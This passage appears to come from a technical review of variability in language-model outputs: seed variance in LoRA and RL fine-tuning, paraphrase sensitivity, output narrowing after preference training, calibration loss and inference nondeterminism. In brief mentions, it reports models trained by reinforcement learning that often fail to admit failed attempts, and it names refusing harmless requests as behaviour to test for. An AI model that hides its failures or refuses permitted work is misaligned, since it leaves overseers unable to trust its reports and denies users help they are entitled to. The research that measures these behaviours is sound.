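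With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from E answers divided the variance by about E, as expected, and didn't change the bias. For example, if squared bias is 0.10 and variance is 0.30, averaging ten answers lowers the total error from 0.40 to 0.13, but more answers can't bring it below 0.10. Agents usually can't average actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### How well do the findings survive criticism?

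One criticism is that the variance share can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong, which makes it unsuitable as a reliability score. Hägele and colleagues called it "incoherence" in the abstract listed for the ICLR conference, but the revised paper uses the clearer term "error-incoherence".

The main result does not follow from arithmetic alone. This answers another objection, that the result is trivial because models naturally make more random mistakes on harder tasks. Suppose a model always answers half of a set of hard questions correctly and always misses the rest. Its error rate is 50 percent, and variance contributes none of the error. If it instead got each of the missed questions right half the time, its error rate would be 25 percent, and variance would contribute half of the error. Harder questions could produce either pattern, so finding out which one occurs required measurement.

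More seriously, the comparison within each question does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Some wrong answers may take longer to justify, so longer samples would contain a greater variety of them. Uncertainty may also make a model both reason longer and choose less predictably. When the study directly increased the amount of reasoning by raising the user-set limit, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An operator can treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign, but these results give no reason to force the model to think less.

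Critics also objected to the emphasis on larger models becoming less consistent in their errors. The published evidence supports the critics for language models on ordinary benchmarks. The clearest increases in inconsistency came from two other experiments. In one, people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. In the other, small purpose-built networks imitated a mathematical optimization procedure. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and this kind of inconsistency as "inconsistent" in their blog post.

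The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended this extrapolation by arguing that measured relationships between kinds of error will predict the failures of far more capable systems better than thought experiments will. That may be right, but the study tested models from 2025, mostly on tasks with a known correct answer. Later results from *DMAIC-Bench* also show that capable agents can repeatedly fail in the same direction on long tasks.

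### How can outputs branch less while results vary more?

Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models have few effective choices per token and that the number tends to fall as an answer gets longer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that errors vary more when reasoning is long, because one study measured choices per token and the other measured variation in errors.

The branching factor is an average per token, so an answer's total entropy also depends on its length. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a branching factor of 1.23 has an entropy of about 207 nats, while an answer of 5,000 tokens with a lower factor of 1.15 has about 699. The model can therefore write the longer answer in far more ways, even though it is more predictable at each step.

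As with the insurance letters, more possible texts lead to more possible results only if a choice made in the text affects the result. One such choice is enough, such as an early choice of method in a long calculation.

Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared long and short reasoning from the same model. Training could make a model more consistent on average while leaving its long answers less consistent than its short ones. Hägele and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, so this explanation for their differing results is plausible but unproven. A direct test would record both token probabilities and Hägele and colleagues' measure for the same answers.

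### Does rewording a request still change the result?

Rewording a task still affects some released models, especially on tasks they can approach in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The newest models were modestly better overall.

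The agents handled technical problems better. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent and, in a separate test, changed the names and formats of data. Most models recovered well from both. On τ-bench, only a few actions are available, so an agent that slightly misreads the request often still takes the same action. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search and affect every later step.

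The score compares averages, so it can miss inconsistency. If an agent solves only the first half of the tasks in their original wording and only the second half after paraphrasing, its accuracy stays the same and it gets a perfect score, even though every outcome has reversed. The researchers also cap the score at 1, so a chance loss in accuracy lowers it but a chance gain can't raise it above 1. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some requests, as the models in Priest's study of consumer complaints sometimes did.

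All 15 models had been post-trained, so the comparison cannot show whether instruction tuning made them less sensitive to wording than their base models. Yu and colleagues tested the same Qwen3-8B model before and after fine-tuning on difficult paraphrases, which gives more direct evidence that training can help. But they used SFT on data chosen for that purpose, which differs from the general post-training of a commercial model.

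### Why RLHF can't take the credit

Two models from the same company may differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. The newer one may also have had more SFT or more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it may reason before it acts. If it succeeds more consistently, any of these differences could be responsible.

Rabanser and colleagues found noticeable improvements in recent models' safety and in the accuracy of their confidence estimates. They suggest that developers deliberately trained for these qualities, but acknowledge that they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

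An agent's results also depend on the software around the model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying each deployed system separately instead of the model. The system includes the model version, the controlling software, the tools, the access rights and the operating environment, and a change to any of these may require new tests. Two agents built on the same RLHF-trained model could therefore differ greatly in how often they succeed.

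A fair test of RLHF would start from a model that has already had SFT, since a base model often can't follow the instructions an agent needs. Developers would train one copy with RLHF and another with the same amount of further SFT, then run both many times on each task with the same tools and settings. They would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds. None of these agent studies did this. The closest evidence comes from earlier comparisons, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct varied less than its equally accurate base model on science and mathematics questions, but that difference reflects all of its post-training, not just RLHF.

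## How much variation does the training run itself add?

The same fine-tuning recipe can produce many different models. The result depends on random choices, including the order of the training examples, the initial weights of a LoRA adapter and, in reinforcement learning, the answers that the model samples and then learns from. A model can therefore answer consistently from one request to the next, while retraining with the same recipe produces a model that answers differently.

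### Variation within a model and between training runs

Suppose the model from training run s approves a particular claim with probability p_s. If approval counts as 1 and any other decision as 0, the variance over all runs and all answers is

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_s(1 − p_s) + variance of p_s

where p̄ is the average approval probability. The mean of p_s(1 − p_s) is the variance within a trained model, and the variance of p_s is the training-run variance. The table shows three recipes, each with an even chance of producing either of two models.

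| Approval probability of the two possible models | Variance within a model | Variance between training runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the last recipe, a customer gets the same decision every time they ask, but the next retraining has an even chance of reversing it. Setting the temperature to 0 turns the middle recipe into the last one, so the total stays at 0.25, but all of it is now between training runs.

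Testing one model more thoroughly does not reveal how much training runs differ. The variance of an average over N answers from one model is the within-model variance divided by N, plus the full between-run variance. A thousand answers measure the current model's approval rate precisely but don't show what the next model's rate will be. For the same reason, when Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model fixed, errors specific to its training run count as bias.

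### Equal scores, different answers

Two training runs can get almost the same score while answering different questions correctly. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The classifier always picks its top label, so differences between runs come from training rather than from sampling.

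| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Answers on which two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 94.8% |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.4% | 2.83 points | 79.1% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.2% | 12.83 points | 67.6% |

On BoolQ, two runs gave different answers to about one question in 19, but their scores barely differed because the newly correct answers offset the newly wrong ones.

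The figures Zhou and colleagues emphasize, from a paraphrase task called MRPC, contain an error. They report an average accuracy of 90.3 percent but say two runs were both correct on only 52.3 percent of items. Two models that are each wrong on about 10 percent of items must both be right on at least 80 percent of them. The BoolQ figures are consistent with one another and support a more modest version of the same point.

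LoRA adapters also vary from one training run to the next. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes retraining a 7-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, which is LoRA on a base model stored at reduced precision. Adapters trained on the same examples with different seeds disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. The amount of training data that worked best also depended on the seed. But nine adapters, trained on three different amounts of data, all got the same 18 items wrong, so some errors persist across training runs.

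### Does LoRA vary more between runs than full fine-tuning?

LoRA results can vary more between training runs, especially at very low rank or with a poorly chosen learning rate. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Rathor and Azzam (2026) used SFT to teach T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, to turn questions into database queries. They trained each version with three seeds and measured the share of queries that exactly matched the reference.

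| Training | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.491 | 0.042 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.589 | 0.013 |
| QLoRA, rank 8, 8-bit base model | 0.535 | 0.006 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.703 | 0.008 |

The spread across seeds shrinks as the rank rises, but three seeds are too few to measure it well. Squaring the standard deviations gives rank-2 LoRA about 69 times the variance of full fine-tuning. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a similar ratio of 71 between two kinds of adapter after three seeds, and that result was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The ratio fell to 1.9 with a fourth seed for each adapter and to 1.2 with six. The pattern across ranks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rathor and Azzam used the same three seeds at every rank, and seed 42 always scored best. At rank 2 it scored 0.386, while the other two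 scored 0.278 and 0.276.

A larger test suggests that the learning rate is often the cause. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter classifier to recognize unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds for LoRA and 15 for full fine-tuning. They first used learning rates from earlier research, then searched for the best rate for each method on separate data and repeated the test.

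| Learning rates | LoRA accuracy (standard deviation) | Full fine-tuning accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier research | 82.6% (2.0 points) | 84.6% (0.4 points) |
| Tuned | 84.4% (0.7 points) | 84.1% (0.6 points) |

At the original rates, LoRA's standard deviation was about five times as large, mostly because three of its 15 runs scored between 77.7 and 80.7 percent. Both searches selected a quarter of the original rate, which almost eliminated the difference in standard deviation. LoRA was much more sensitive to a rate that was too high, as the review by He, Ye and colleagues suggests it would be.

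In other studies, LoRA runs have differed little. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three rank-16 adapters trained with SFT answered between 52.0 and 52.2 percent of trivia questions correctly. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), the standard deviation across LoRA seeds was between 0.9 and 1.6 points on four reading and mathematics tasks. These results also rest on three seeds each, but they make it unlikely that using LoRA is enough by itself to make training unrepeatable.

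### When a new seed matters more than a new recipe

Differences between runs can be larger than the improvements a developer is trying to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used SFT with a rank-32 adapter to make a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model reason in Greek. After comparing many datasets and recipes, they retrained one version, changing only the seed.

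| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median Greek share of reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every effect the researchers had measured by comparing single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions. They kept only one difference between recipes, because it separated two groups of models across 15 training runs.

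The researchers call training variance "roughly twice as large" as sampling error. Sampling error here means the uncertainty from testing on one set of 1,000 questions, not the random choice of tokens. They compare the two in points (a standard deviation of 4.4 and a range of 7.7, against a margin of ±3.4), so the ratio of variances would be at least four. The figure is also very uncertain, because with three runs the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

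The language and length of the reasoning varied far less than the score. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The answer format varied much more, and some of seed 43's lost accuracy may come from missing answer lines rather than worse reasoning.

### Whether a model acknowledges its failures

Reinforcement learning can produce models that are about equally capable but behave very differently when they fail. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first used SFT to teach small models to solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The SFT stage also taught the models to say so when they had found no solution. The researchers then applied RLVR with no KL penalty and rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the RLVR stage up to 20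 times per model and measured how often each finished model acknowledged a failed attempt, which they call failure disclosure.

| Model, algorithm and task | Runs | Problems solved | Failures disclosed | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% | 3.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B, GRPO, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% | 7.9 |
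| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO, Countdown | 8 | 23–26% | 67–81% | 3.6 |

In the first row, the standard deviation was 0.185 for disclosure and 0.047 for problems solved. Average disclosure hardly changed during training, from 0.677 to 0.628, because ten runs ended above the starting model and ten below it. A developer who looked only at that average would miss the differences between runs, which matter because each user uses just one of these models.

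Some of the spread comes from how the models phrase their admissions. The main measure searches for certain phrases, and with the broadest definition the standard deviation falls to 0.113, still more than twice that for problems solved. Small tests with Gemma, Phi and a distilled Qwen model did not reproduce the effect. None of these experiments used a reward model fitted to human preferences, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown.

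Tiny differences during training changed the outcome. Feng and colleagues resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the random draws used to sample its answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, final disclosure ranged from 11 to 88 percent. In another test, they kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of work, which affects rounding but not the mathematics. Disclosure ranged from 19 to 85 percent.

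Recording the seed is not enough to reproduce a model. When Feng and colleagues fixed both the seed and the computing setup, all five repeats were identical. But in *AQLoRA*, where the software did not enforce repeatable arithmetic, runs with the same seed varied about as much as runs with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 points).

Feng and colleagues suggest that a behavior drifts when training does not specify when it should occur. To test this, they taught models the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined its use, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

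The results for SFT fit this explanation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used Greek reasoning text throughout the relevant training data, and their models' reasoning language did not vary. In the prompt-safety study, accuracy on prompts like those in training varied by about 1.5 points across seeds, while the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the classifiers wrongly flagged varied by 13 to 18 points in some versions.

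### Holding the model near its starting point

A KL penalty can make retrained models more alike. Feng and colleagues applied one only to failed answers that were in the correct format, a method they call anchoring. The standard deviation of disclosure fell from 0.189 to 0.089 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown.

The anchored models learned the task more slowly. When the researchers compared them with unanchored models from an earlier stage of training that solved the same share of problems, the unanchored standard deviation was 0.139. Slower learning could therefore explain about half of the improvement. On the shortest-path task, anchoring reduced the spread to about 30 percent of its former level, but the share of problems solved fell by about 8 percentage points.

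The results were better with the 7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, average disclosure rose from 52 to 84 percent, and the share of problems solved rose by 6.9 points. Since this is one model on one task, it doesn't show that larger models avoid the drawback. Anchoring preserves whatever the starting model does, so it is useful only if that model already behaves well.

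### How many runs to train and what to compare

The number of runs a developer needs depends on the behavior and on the size of the change that matters. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference Δ between two recipes at the usual 5 percent significance level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the approximate formula

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where n is the number of runs per recipe and σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per recipe and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Applied to the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown models, the formula gives about 5 runs per recipe to detect a 10-point change in problems solved, but about 72 to detect the same change in failure disclosure. With anchoring, the second number falls to about 17.

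A developer who retrains every quarter usually needs to know only how far the next model may differ from the current one by chance. If both come from the same recipe, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√2. For disclosure in the unanchored Countdown runs, that is about 26 points, so a large change after retraining would not by itself show that the new data caused it.

Three runs can reveal a serious problem but give a poor estimate of σ. If run-to-run differences follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to six times it with three runs, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times it with ten. A small number of runs can also miss occasional failures. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, the chance of seeing at least one bad run is 27 percent with three runs and 65 percent with ten. Ten runs are feasible with small adapters, but for a large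 model trained with reinforcement learning, it may be more practical to test the chosen model directly for each behavior that matters.

The comparison should cover individual answers as well as averages, on a fixed set of requests that includes real borderline cases. It should also cover behavior that the training objective does not directly reward, such as following the answer format, refusing harmless requests and acknowledging failure. Choosing the most accurate of several runs would not ensure that the model also does well on these. Across the 20 Qwen runs on Countdown, the correlation between problems solved and failures disclosed was about −0.03.

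## What is lost when outputs narrow, and can training keep it?

When outputs narrow, users may miss good alternative answers, the outputs may no longer reflect the model's uncertainty, and the model may be unable to produce a requested mix of answers. Researchers have changed the training objective to preserve more variety, and in small tests some versions did so without lowering average quality. However, many deployed tasks need only one answer, so losing the alternatives matters little for them.

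### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They drew 50 answers to each request at temperature 1 and compared the answers' embeddings. When the answers came from the same model, their average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 percent of requests. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise the same phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

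Some of this similarity arises because the answers address the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers to the same request where the two answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20 to 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

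When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study reports human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot sample from crowdworkers but did not use it, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. The studies also didn't compare models before and after post-training, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from RLHF.

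Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how RLHF could contribute to narrowing. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating when people considered the answers about equally good. Part of that drop is a statistical artifact, because nearly equal ratings leave little variation to predict. But if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, RLHF with a small β can turn a slight difference in score into near-certainty that the language model will give the higher-scoring answer.

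### Why shared errors matter more

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening model wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified people. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten models make the same errors, the chance is one in ten. Qualified applicants average one wrongful rejection each in both cases, but in the second case all the rejections fall on the same people, and applying elsewhere doesn't help them.

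*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which Jiang and colleagues cite, raises this concern. If models share errors, the common safeguard of asking a second company's model for another opinion is also weaker. However, similar marketing copy is not evidence that the models make the same hiring mistakes. A shared error also has an advantage, because a provider can correct it for many users at once after someone finds it.

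### Random choices and original poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with several post-trained versions. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favored 7. Their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base models'.

The researchers then had the models play two games against an opponent that knew the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

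| Version | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe with reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

SFT produces the largest single drop in hide and seek, while the reinforcement learning at the end of the Tulu recipe makes little difference. That reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, and Meta's recipe combined SFT, DPO and selection among sampled answers, so the results are not a test of RLHF in the strict sense.

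In four small poetry contests, human judges always chose one of the base model's poems as the most original but never as the most pleasant. In three of the four, they preferred a post-trained model's poem overall. Training on such preferences will tend to reduce originality, but most readers may be happy with that trade-off.

### Losing the signs of doubt

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 percent, 80 percent should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

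ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A model that is 99 percent confident in every answer but right 80 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0.19. If its operator has people review only answers with confidence below 90 percent, nobody will check its mistakes.

The GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023) gives an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training that included RLHF. On a set of multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

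More recently, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) used DPO with LoRA to train a Mistral-7B model that had already had SFT. The model's calibration became significantly worse on both TruthfulQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* links entropy collapse to worse calibration, which suggests that RLVR can have the same effect.

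An operator can sometimes repair calibration without further training. Suppose a model with two options gives its chosen answer a probability of 99 percent but is right 80 percent of the time. Dividing its scores by a temperature of about 3.3 lowers the 99 percent to 80 percent. The software can still choose the top answer every time and use the adjusted probability only as a warning. The warning can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones if the model is equally confident in both, because the adjustment leaves their probabilities equal.

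Disagreement among repeated answers can warn that a model is wrong, and narrowing can remove this warning too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that after preference training, 40 to 79 percent of TruthfulQA questions each got sampled answers that all had the same meaning. On those questions, the answers agree whether the model is right or wrong. Liu attributes the loss to DPO and found that SFT preserved diversity, whereas in Olmo 3 SFT removed most of it.

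### Producing a requested mix

Some tasks need a particular distribution of answers rather than a single good one. A model that simulates survey respondents should reproduce the range of opinion in a population, and a model that assigns people to groups at random should not favor anyone.

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey in which four policies have 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent support. If the rewards reflect these shares under the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model gives all four policies equal probability, and β is 0.1, then the optimal RLHF model will choose the most popular policy about 99.996 percent of the time, and a thousand simulated respondents would usually all choose it.

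Models can also fail to sample from a distribution that they can describe correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. One corrective prompt in the study tells the model to draw a number between 0 and 1 and then look up the corresponding option. In principle, this only moves the problem, because the model still has to draw the number at random.

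### When the alternatives have no value

Losing this variety does no harm in many deployed tasks. A customer asking what a warranty covers needs the correct answer, and Karouzos and colleagues found that some of the variety that post-training removes consists of errors. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that narrowing sometimes improves results, for instance by making efficient code more common, but it also reports models refusing to share diverse opinions.

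Narrowing can also filter out noise. Raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in one of the datasets Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be random error, in which case favoring the majority reduces the error as a vote would. West and Potts write that losing unpredictability may even be good for safety, because agents usually need to be unpredictable in competitive and possibly deceptive situations.

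The argument is weakest for warning signs, which matter even when only one answer is correct. But a developer can keep these signs and still get consistent decisions. If a model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 80 percent to "approve" and 20 percent to "refer", software that always takes the top option will approve every time, and the operator can still see the model's uncertainty.

### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

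Raising the temperature restores some variety but also makes nonsense more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes in the next-token probabilities. First, models don't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. Second, they put most of the probability on a few valid tokens and spread the rest over a long tail. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, which contains both valid and invalid tokens.

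To test the ranking, the researchers forced a model to use different next tokens, let it complete each text and had a judging model decide whether the result was valid. They then looked for the best cutoff for discarding lower-ranked tokens. Even the best cutoff discarded valid tokens or kept invalid ones, and larger models did only slightly better.

Small losses at each step compound. If a cutoff keeps 90 percent of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12 percent of the valid texts remain possible. Training can address the problem more directly than a cutoff can, since it can change both the ranking of continuations and their probabilities.

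### Splitting the KL penalty

In RLHF, β controls both effects of the KL penalty, the push toward variety and the pull toward the reference model's likely text. Slocum and colleagues give each its own setting in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL). With p for the trained model, q for the reference model and r for the reward, the objective is

J = Σ p(y) r(y) + αH(p) + β Σ p(y) log q(y)

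H(p) is the entropy of the outputs, and the last sum is the negative of the cross-entropy. The optimum is

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

If α equals β, this is the usual RLHF optimum. A larger α flattens the distribution, as raising the temperature to α/β would if temperature applied to whole answers. In the survey example, setting α to 1 would restore the original shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

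For a one-token decision, SPL therefore has no advantage over sampling the RLHF optimum at a higher temperature. For claim 1 in the insurance example, doubling α from 0.5 to 1 changes the probabilities from 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07 to 0.27, 0.56 and 0.17. The decisions become more varied, but the average reward falls from 0.76 to 0.56.

Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, so longer answers have more chances to go wrong. SPL instead flattens the probabilities of complete answers, which keeps better answers more likely than worse ones.

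Slocum and colleagues tested a version of SPL that trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, using LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and it also beat the alternative sampling methods in six. Quality still fell when they increased diversity far enough.

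On mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium questions, while SPL helped on hard ones when the model had many attempts. On the hardest school mathematics problems, SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. SPL also restored calibration. At higher settings of α, the model was better calibrated than before preference training, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

### Maximizing entropy without lowering quality

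Pan and colleagues instead look for the most varied distribution whose average reward is at least as high as that of the RLHF optimum. Their method is called QEMPO, and its solution is

p*(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y))

where λ is just large enough to reach the required reward. The reference model has disappeared from the formula, so two answers with the same reward become equally likely, even if one was much more common before training. The drawback is that only the reward now holds back nonsense, and there are vastly more nonsensical texts than good ones.

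The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models on the same preference data with each method. Each table cell gives average diversity (higher means more varied), followed by a quality score out of 10 from GPT-4o. The paper labels the DPO column "RLHF", but the training follows the setup of Zephyr, which used DPO.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SPL | QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 |
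| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

All four models gave more varied answers when trained with QEMPO than with DPO, and the quality was equal or slightly higher. The quality gains on the two larger models are too small to be meaningful. All four models had already been post-trained, so the test shows how to avoid further narrowing, not how to recover a base model's variety.

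Pan and colleagues' second method, QEMPO-KL, has the same loss as SPL with the constants written differently. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B, QEMPO-KL scored 39.7 for diversity and 7.31 for quality, well above SPL on both. The gap must come from the settings or the implementation, so Pan and colleagues' conclusion from the Llama results that SPL is unstable is doubtful. A developer would need to tune either method for each model.

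Rewarding entropy also caused trouble in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models became more random on questions they were getting wrong, and their rewards fell sharply. The researchers fixed this by encouraging entropy only when the answers were correct. Pass@1 was then about the same as with the standard objective, and pass@k was higher for large k, especially on harder problems.

### Variety only when someone asks for it

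A developer may want consistent answers by default and varied ones on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which special tokens select different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers using a similar control, and reports that this also kept the model's attempts varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

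Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which needs no training, as a remedy for the narrowing they trace to typicality bias. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. Software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. This uses the model's ability to describe a distribution and leaves the random draw to software, which can do it properly.

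In Verbalized Sampling, asking for probabilities may contribute less to diversity than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions different prompts elicited. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent after a plain request for many answers and 77.6 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent. The test didn't measure whether the stated probabilities were accurate.

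Listing answers helps because the earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. West and Potts found the same effect when they asked for ten random numbers at once. The frequencies became much more even, although the post-trained models repeated numbers less often than chance would. But if every user receives the same list of five jokes, all the users together still get only those five, however varied the list is.

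## Which sources of variation need a remedy other than training?

Training can't control how a server does its arithmetic or when a provider replaces the model. Even for variation from sampling and wording, remedies that use fewer resources than training often work.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text

Answers can still vary at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computing each token's score means adding thousands of numbers, and the total can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

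*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this variation to the way servers batch requests. A server processes requests from several users together, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch, so the order of the additions changes with it. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the changes look random to them. The post rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions in parallel and their order depends on which finishes first, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

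The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". One changed token can alter everything that follows, and after 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs had less than an 8 percent chance of matching exactly.

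Some of these differences are harmless, since Queens is in New York City, but rounding can also change a model's accuracy. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition across these setups was 9.2 percentage points with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation with bfloat16 was about 1 point.

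### Why training makes token flips rarer but can't eliminate them

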